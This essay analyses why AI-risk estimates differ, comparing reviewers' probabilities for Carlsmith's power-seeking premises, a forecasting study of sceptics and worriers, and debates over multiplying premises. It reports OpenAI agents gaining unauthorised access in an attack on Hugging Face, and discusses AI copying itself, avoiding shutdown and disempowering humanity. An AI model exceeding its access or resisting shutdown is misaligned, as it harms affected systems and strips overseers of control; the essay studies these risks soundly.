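The more someone expected a warning shot, the less its arrival should lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% if a warning shot comes and 50% if none does. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a warning starts with an estimate of 41% and can lower it to 20% when one comes. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance starts at 23% and can lower it by only three points. Someone who was certain of a warning already had an estimate of 20% and should keep it, unless the incident or the response to it differed from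 what they expected.

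## Which premises account for the gap between high and low estimates

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report, and twelve of them let him publish their comments between 2021 and 2023. Most gave a probability for every premise, and their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to 65%. The table lists their original figures, from the highest overall estimate to the lowest. It omits Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument and gave an estimate above 77%.

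| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total | Main objection to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | AI will come sooner, and useful warnings may not come at all |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | It underrates the danger of having many developers |
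| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | It neglects the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | It assumes people decide too rationally whether to deploy AI |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | (author) |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | Perhaps people should have given the AI power anyway |
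| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | AI is far off, and building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | People will learn from small failures and prevent large ones |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | People can correct failures, and AI's values may be only slightly wrong |
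| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | It may be easy to select for AI that does not seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% | It ignores links between misalignment and human misuse |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | It gives too little reason to think AI would seek power |

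The computer scientist may have misread the last premise, so that row is hard to interpret. The other rows show that a low total does not require low figures for every premise. Thorstad's total is the lowest, yet he was more confident than Carlsmith in the premise about timelines and in the premise that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Two reviewers, Wallace and the software engineer, both put the risk at 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace, a philosopher, thought the relevant AI was unlikely to exist by 2070, but would almost certainly do enormous damage if it did exist and proved hard to align. The engineer thought such AI was very likely and would be hard to align, but expected people to fix the problem while the damage was still small. Rapid progress in AI should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's, while a trillion-dollar accident should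 change the engineer's more. If the engineer adopted Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures, their total would rise from about 2% to 15%.

### Dividing a gap among the premises

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, while Aschenbrenner's figures multiply to 0.5%, an 84-fold difference. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is higher than 44%, partly because he distrusts multiplying so many stages.

Subtraction is a poor way to measure how much each premise contributes to this gap, because the result depends on whose estimates we start from. If Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's figure for disempowerment, his total would rise by 2 percentage points. If Kokotajlo adopted Aschenbrenner's figure, his total would fall by 34 points, even though the disagreement about the premise is the same in both cases.

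Ratios do not have this problem. Kokotajlo's figure for disempowerment is 4.75 times Aschenbrenner's, whoever goes first, and the six ratios multiply to 84. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can give each premise a share of the gap:

share = log(ratio for the premise) / log(ratio of the totals)

For disempowerment, this is log(4.75) / log(84), or about 35%. The next table gives the shares for this pair and two others. The shares are illustrations calculated from the reviewers' figures, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

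| Premise | Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner | Carlsmith and Garfinkel | Kokotajlo and Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% | 30% | under 1% |
| Incentives | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| High-impact failures | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 35% | 11% | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| Size of the gap | 84-fold | 13-fold | 2-million-fold |

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagreed most about whether people could recover once AI had done great damage. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He expected people to have good cybersecurity, control over computer chips, and help from other AI systems. He also thought the AI systems in charge would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than ours. Kokotajlo expected people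 to respond badly and thought they would almost certainly lose control once failures became that large.

Garfinkel differed from Carlsmith most on alignment difficulty, because he thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Their second-largest difference was on timelines. Disempowerment accounts for only a ninth of the gap between their estimates, so an argument that AI could defeat any human resistance would have done little to close it. The same argument would have done more to close the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed the report, because they thought disempowerment far less likely than he did, although they thought alignment harder.

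Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for 82% of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates. Timelines account for almost none of it, because Kokotajlo gave that premise 77% and Thorstad gave it 75%. Incentives account for little of the gap in any of the three comparisons, although a few reviewers gave the incentives premise only 50%.

These shares show which premises people assigned their doubts to, which partly depends on how they read the premises. Someone who thinks AI's values will be only slightly wrong could lower the figure for alignment difficulty, disempowerment or catastrophe. Aschenbrenner assigned much of this doubt to catastrophe, but another reviewer with the same opinion might have assigned it to a different premise.

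Logarithms also give a lot of weight to differences between very small numbers. If Thorstad raised his figure for alignment difficulty from 0.1% to 1%, he would close about a sixth of his gap with Kokotajlo by this measure. But his total risk estimate would still be only 0.0002%, and the change would hardly matter to somebody deciding whether to worry about AI.

### What granting timelines does to the reviewers' totals

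Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all thought the relevant AI would probably still not be feasible to build in 2070. Their doubts are much harder to defend now that AI has taken over a well-protected test network and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The table shows the estimate that results if a reviewer grants the premise in full and changes nothing else. These are illustrations, not the reviewers' present estimates.

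| Reviewer | Original figure for timelines | Product of all premises | Product after granting timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% |

Wallace's estimate rises tenfold, because he was sceptical about when AI would arrive rather than whether it would be dangerous. The result is more than twice the 7.9% that Carlsmith's numbers give after the same concession, but Wallace gave no figure for the catastrophe premise, so the calculation treats it as certain. Garfinkel's estimate more than triples but stays below 2%, because most of his doubts were about other premises.

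The concession reduces the ratio between Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates from 84 to 27. But the difference grows from 43 to 54 percentage points, because raising the higher estimate from 44% to 57% adds more than tripling or quadrupling a very small one. A claim that progress in AI has brought the two sides closer together therefore means little unless it specifies whether it refers to the ratio or the difference.

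In practice, the reviewers could not update their timelines estimates without reconsidering their other estimates. Wallace suspected that people could not build such AI without coming to understand its goals and motivations, and doubted that they would teach it goals by anything as crude as training data. Companies have since built very capable systems mainly by training them on data, and they still understand little about how these systems work. The progress that settles the timelines premise therefore also removes one of his reasons for thinking alignment would be manageable. If he raised his estimate for alignment difficulty from 30% to 50% as well, his total would be about 28%.

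Other lessons from the same progress, such as how well today's models understand human values, could make a reviewer more hopeful about alignment and so lower their estimate. The products in the table are therefore only a starting point.

Some of the reviewers have clearly changed their minds about timing. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI might plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which is hard to square with a 25% chance of the relevant AI by 2070. Kokotajlo and Lifland already expected it early and now expect it even earlier. Thorstad still rejects the argument that AI would seek power. His low overall estimate never depended on slow progress, so fast progress alone gives him little reason to raise it.

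### A study of eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The reviewers mostly worked alone, so their figures don't show whether discussion would have narrowed their differences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

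For eight weeks, the sceptics and worriers read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worrier 31. Every two weeks, a sceptic and a worrier met to summarise each other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worrier gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussions caused little of this small change. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously.

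The study's definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than the usual one. It covered human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a large population living permanently under AI control. One worrier lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive. That would not have been a reason to lower the estimate under the usual definition.

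Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The groups also gave similar forecasts of how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worrier gave an 88% chance.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, and AI to master physical work more slowly than mental work. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, against 4% for the worriers. In Carlsmith's scheme, this last disagreement is partly about incentives, on which the reviewers hardly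 differed.

The groups differed most about whether AI would kill everyone without human help. The worriers gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The figures for extinction through human misuse of AI were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold gap. Many sceptics thought killing every person would be extremely difficult even for an AI with that goal, and they saw no convincing evidence that AI would have it.

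The gap was much smaller for a broader set of harms over a longer period. This set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Worriers' median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three shorter periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians don't necessarily sum. Over the whole period, the two groups nearly agree that severe harm from AI is likely enough to worry about. Several sceptics found even their own estimates of extinction alarmingly high. But nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and many in both groups said they had little confidence in their answers.

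A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argues that if the case for high risk can't persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This argument has some force, since the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about politics that resolve within two years. They also seem to have judged AI progress poorly. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that had occurred by 2025, though the experts in the tournament also underestimated progress. That record is evidence against the forecast that AI won't take charge until 2450, but weaker evidence against the sceptics' doubts about whether AI would want to kill people.

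### Which discoveries would change their minds

The participants proposed dozens of possible cruxes, almost all of which will be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory.

The study illustrates its effect with a sceptic it calls Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worrier it calls Yael, who put it at 22.9%. They were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reached that conclusion, they expected to be 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. If it didn't, Yael would become less worried and they would be 19.2 points apart. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR would reach that conclusion, so the gap they should expect is

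0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

This is only about 5% smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues also get about 5% using a more complicated measure of disagreement based on logarithms.

Part of the reason is that someone with a low estimate can't consistently think they will probably raise it a lot. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because then their estimate should already be higher than 0.1%. The sceptics said the METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

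It is unclear whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's agents gained access nobody had given them when they attacked Hugging Face, but the attack did not show that they could copy themselves elsewhere and survive a serious attempt to shut them down. The question also requires an evaluator to reach a conclusion about all three abilities, under real conditions or in a close simulation.

There is a better case that another of the sceptics' best cruxes has been met. This one was whether a developer would try to disable an AI that had cost at least $10 million after the AI sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and the median worrier 30%. OpenAI took the main model involved in the July attack out of use, which arguably meets the condition if the model cost that much. In 2023, the sceptics said such an event would leave their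 estimate at 0.2%, while the worriers said it would put theirs at 30%, so it would widen the gap between the groups in percentage points.

Both groups had expected a breakthrough in mathematics to affect their estimates even less. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the worriers 10%, that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's proof met that condition more than three years early. The sceptics had expected such a result to leave their estimate at 0.12%, and the worriers had expected to be slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened.

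Some events would raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower other people's. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it. METR (2025) describes a similar disagreement among experts about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study to find out where the experts differ.

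For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worriers' median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Nanda, said they had halved their own estimates. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response. Christiano, at least, has not halved his so far.

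The answers may not reliably predict how people would really react. After about ten minutes' thought, the worriers' median answer was that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, their median answer was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. The study's original subtitle mentioned both the potential and the pitfalls of adversarial collaboration, but the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), had a new subtitle that referred to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

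### Whether ignorance or values explain the disagreement

Some people who worry about AI suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Of those familiar with research on supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

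Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be true of some experts, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risk overstated was only −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. A short reading about AI risk had little effect on the experts' views. The 22-person study is stronger evidence that unfamiliarity is not the explanation, because its sceptics spent weeks learning the arguments and still did not believe them.

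The survey is more useful for showing how opinions cluster. Experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think people could switch it off. These beliefs concern two different premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but people seem to accept or reject both together. Carlsmith's reviewers show a similar pattern. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high figures for both premises, and Garfinkel and Thorstad gave low ones, though the software engineer who put high-impact failures at 10% is as pessimistic as Kokotajlo about both. Someone who comes to see AI as an agent may change their mind about both premises, which would raise their total by more than a calculation that changes one premise at a time would suggest.

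The survey had a response rate of only about 10% and included about ten safety researchers, so it can't be used to estimate how common each outlook is. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought the risks were overstated.

Different values also explain little of the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to early 2026. It compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements from which the others followed. About 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% about predictions, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

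For example, Roman Yampolskiy and the AI scientist Yann LeCun agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can keep control of a system that rewrites itself, and thinks humanity would get no second chance. In Carlsmith's terms, they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether AI would disempower humanity, as Kokotajlo and Thorstad do.

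Podcast guests may argue differently when they have to put numbers on each step. The method also relies on AI models to identify speakers' unstated assumptions, but two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

Koçak and colleagues also counted the explanations that each side gave. Twelve pessimistic guests described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals had no place for humans, while ten optimistic guests said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The optimists were disputing the premise that superintelligence could arrive soon, which recent progress has supported more than any other premise. A guest who made this argument in 2018 and has since abandoned it should be more worried than before, unless they have another reason to expect AI to be safe.

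## Whether multiplying premises gives the right answer

Carlsmith and most of his reviewers broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability. Some people who are worried about AI think that multiplying such figures nearly always gives too low an answer. If they are right, some of the low totals may result more from the method than from the reviewers' beliefs about AI.

### The multi-stage fallacy

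In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage and put his overall chance at 2%. Yudkowsky revisited this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's reasoning, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

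Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply many stages tend to make three mistakes. One is that they don't fully assume the earlier stages have happened. Even someone who knows to do this finds it hard, for example, to imagine watching Trump win again and again, and to work out how much that would change their view of him.

Forecasters also avoid extreme probabilities, because 90% sounds overconfident. To match the markets, a forecaster had to give Trump about 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give more than about 53% to an event with six stages, or about 12% to one with twenty. A determined sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. The remaining mistake is overlooking other routes to the same result, which would make some stages unnecessary.

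In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so an argument with *n* steps comes out at around 1 in 2^*n*. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided up the argument. But if the number of steps determined the answer, Carlsmith's three-step version should have given a higher figure, and it also gave about 5%. He may have chosen the probabilities in that version to match his first estimate.

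Soares then tested himself, having already reached 77% with the three-step version. For the six-step version he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument into more steps had lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the effect.

Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, had a related worry. Good players of strategy board games think about how to secure a win, as well as how to avoid losing. For humanity, a winning position would be one in which nobody was ever likely to deploy an AI that could take over. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether one system, or a few, would disempower people. Readers may forget that every developer has to avoid deploying such a system, and keep avoiding it. Lifland thought this could justify figures close to 100% for some premises, even though such figures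 feel overconfident.

Carlsmith agreed that humanity would need to reach such a position, and that his report could have made this clearer. But he thought that estimating the overall chance of a good future would bring in too much else, including the misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

### When a chain is the right model

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of the many things that would have to go right. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of only one likely route to revival. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had been high enough, so he was not looking for reasons to doubt it.

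Kaufman accepts that people can mislead themselves in this way, but says two examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses often use it to predict what share of potential customers will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. According to a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, used the method all the time. These are fair points, but a business can check its estimates against what thousands of customers did and correct any wrong step, which nobody can do for human extinction.

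Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require several separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying the probabilities is obviously right in that case. The argument about AI also has at least two separate parts, since powerful AI has to arrive and people then have to lose to it, and Carlsmith did not think that dividing it into three was artificial. If one underlying cause drives several steps, he would make that cause a premise. For example, a better forecast of Trump's chances might have started with the probability that he was a very effective campaigner.

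Carlsmith also doubted that his premises left out many routes to the same outcome. Almost any story in which AI seizes power includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control. The main exceptions he could think of were people building dangerous AI without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, or failing at alignment even though it was easy. He did not think such cases made up close to half of the risk. If he was right, including them would less than double his 5%. Lifland's six probabilities multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at about 35% to 40%.

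The blogger who arrived at 2.6% had anticipated the charge too. They said they had assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. They thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that a forecaster can intend to assume the earlier failures without managing to do so. The blogger had also appealed to "the outside view on each step", meaning the general uncertainty about claims of that kind. Harms calls this a nonsense move, because by the later steps a forecaster should be imagining a particular world in which ordinary training has already failed, and general uncertainty about AI is a poor guide to that world.

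### How a shared cause changes the total

An invented example shows how large the error can be. In it, powerful AI arrives in a world that is equally likely to be badly run or well run. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in a badly run world and a 30% chance in a well-run one. Within each kind of world, the premises are independent of one another.

Someone who considers any one premise by itself will give it 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. Multiplying six such figures gives

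0.6^6 ≈ 0.047

But the chance that all six are true is the average of the chances in the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.3^6 ≈ 0.27

The right answer is 27%, nearly six times the 4.7% obtained by multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent. Almost all of the 27% comes from the badly run world, where the premises tend to be true together.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that the world is badly run, which makes the next premise more likely.

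| Premises already true | Chance that the world is badly run | Chance that the next premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One | 75% | 75% |
| Two | 90% | 84% |
| Three | 96% | 88% |
| Four | 99% | 89% |
| Five | 99.6% | 90% |

The six figures in the last column multiply to 27%. Someone who gives the sixth premise 60% has therefore forgotten to assume the first five, which is the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list.

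Carlsmith agreed that the premises might share causes, such as a fast takeoff, a generally incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. But he thought some of the premises had little to do with one another. For example, how hard alignment is does not seem to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond to it. The invented example is extreme because a single cause strongly affects all six premises.

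It would also be wrong to multiply Carlsmith's 5% by six to correct for shared causes, since he already meant his figures to be conditional on the earlier premises. A better test is whether the later figures are high enough given those premises. His 40% for disempowerment assumes that alignment has proved hard and that companies have still deployed systems that did a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who thinks such a world is badly run might raise that figure to 60%, which would bring the total to 7.7%.

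Shared causes can also make multiplying the premises' probabilities give too high an answer. If AI is obviously dangerous, an enormous accident might be 90% likely but a loss of control only 30% likely, because everyone is on guard. If AI seems harmless, the accident might be 30% likely and the loss of control 90%. If these two cases are equally likely, each event has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying those gives 36%, but the chance that both events happen is only 27%.

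### Describing survival as a chain

Soares's remedy was to describe humanity's survival as a chain of steps too, and then reconcile the two answers. He supposed, for example, that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. If someone gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. If they had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, their overall chance would be 46%.

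Harms has a simpler example. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each one of them. A forecaster who knows nothing special about the year 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving it. Giving every year 99% implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. If the forecaster gave 99% to each month instead, humanity's chance of surviving the century would be about one in 170,000. Long chains therefore lower the estimated probability of whichever outcome the forecaster has divided into steps, so they don't favour optimists in particular.

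Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask the optimist to explain how humanity will survive. They think critics find it too easy to call each story of destruction speculative, when the stories in which people survive may be just as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Ban: humanity forbids the research that would make it so.
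- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulty. Recent progress is evidence against a plateau, and competition between companies and countries makes a ban less likely. People and AI may compete for resources, and an AI may object to human plans to control it. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful.

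The four stories work like successive layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The table gives the results for five imaginary people. Each story's figure is the chance that it comes true if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
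| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The believer in alignment, for example, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems that rule the world but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. These results cover a few thousand years, so they are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

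Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That ratio applies to the chance of destruction, which the optimist puts at 0.01% and the pessimist at 65.6%. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, which differ by a factor of only 2.9.

They also argue that it is hard to keep the risk below 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that a plateau or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI still accepts a 20% chance that it will appear. To stay under 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. This calculation is a useful check on anyone who calls the risk negligible without saying why, but many critics would readily accept the 75%. The blogger's two chances for alignment to succeed already come to 91%. Recent progress makes the requirement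 stricter, since few people would now be 80% sure of a plateau or a ban. If extremely powerful AI is 90% likely, the later safeguards have to work more than 94% of the time.

This is not quite the reversal Soares asked for, because the probability of destruction still comes from multiplying, with four factors instead of six. Any one of the four stories is enough to save humanity, so all four must fail. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is 1 in 2^4, which someone could reach by giving a noncommittal 50% to every question.

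The layers could also fail together, as could the checkpoints for stopping a dangerous AI. Someone who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist might give each a 50% chance of being right. Each layer, taken separately, would then look 50% likely to fail, as it does to the moderate optimist. But this person should put the overall risk at 33%, the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, not at the 6.25% that comes from multiplying the layers' separate chances of failing.

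### What admitting uncertainty does to an estimate

"I'm not sure" may sound like a way of staying out of the dispute, but for someone with a very low or very high estimate it is a substantial concession. Like the blogger who considered Shulman's higher figure, a person may calculate a risk of 1%, and yet see a one in ten chance that the people who say 30% are right. Their estimate should then be

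0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

Allowing for the chance of being wrong also lowers high estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, but sees a one in ten chance that the right figure is 10%, should lower their estimate to 86.5%. That drop of 8.5 percentage points nearly triples humanity's estimated chance of survival, from 5% to 13.5%.

Averaging is justified when the weights are the person's own probabilities that each estimate is right. People don't have to give weight to a figure just because someone published it; if they did, extreme claims could dominate the average. The rival view should rest on evidence or reasoning that the person can't confidently dismiss, and both figures must cover the same outcome and deadline. If the person already chose cautious probabilities for each step of the first estimate in case the pessimists were right, averaging would count the same doubt twice. Ten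 people who took their estimate from the same report should get little more weight than one.

Private evidence makes the weights harder to choose. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none, and that a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading their short book is making a mistake. Readers can't examine those failed attempts, so they have to decide how much a small group's failures show about the problem, which is partly a judgement about the group.

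Some people object to averages altogether. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* allows the probability of each step to be uncertain, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and it finds that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates therefore warns that "means are misleading". The person whose estimate was 3.9% could say something similar, since they think it 90% likely that the right figure is only 1%. But they don't know which figure is right, so they still need the average to estimate the chance of catastrophe. The spread also shows how much they might gain by finding out.

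Uncertainty about a premise does not determine its probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* includes the claim that "reasonable uncertainty" should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replies that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so we should start with a much lower probability for the next decade and raise it only if there is evidence. The principle is right, although by the end of 2026 there is plenty of evidence that AI is advancing quickly. Someone who gives disempowerment a 10% probability only because nobody can rule it out still needs a reason for choosing 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

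### Whether anyone should give a number

Hubinger made this a public dispute in September 2026 when he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Axios reported that many people saw the post, published weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, as either a terrible blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. The writer Cal Newport treated the forecast as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left out "greater than" and so presented Hubinger's lower limit as his estimate.

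In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that a probability from the head of a research team sounds like an expert measurement, but that this one was not. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that rough probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but thinks researchers should warn the public without them.

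Gold is right that the figure has no track record behind it, but neither does a figure of 0.01%, so the objection doesn't support people who think the risk is tiny. Someone who avoids numbers still has to judge how likely the risk is. Yann LeCun, according to Axios, says that any guess is a wild one, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is itself a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told Carlsmith's reviewers that even rough probabilities were better than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Such words can hide large disagreements. Thorstad and Kokotajlo could both have called a catastrophe "possible", even though their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

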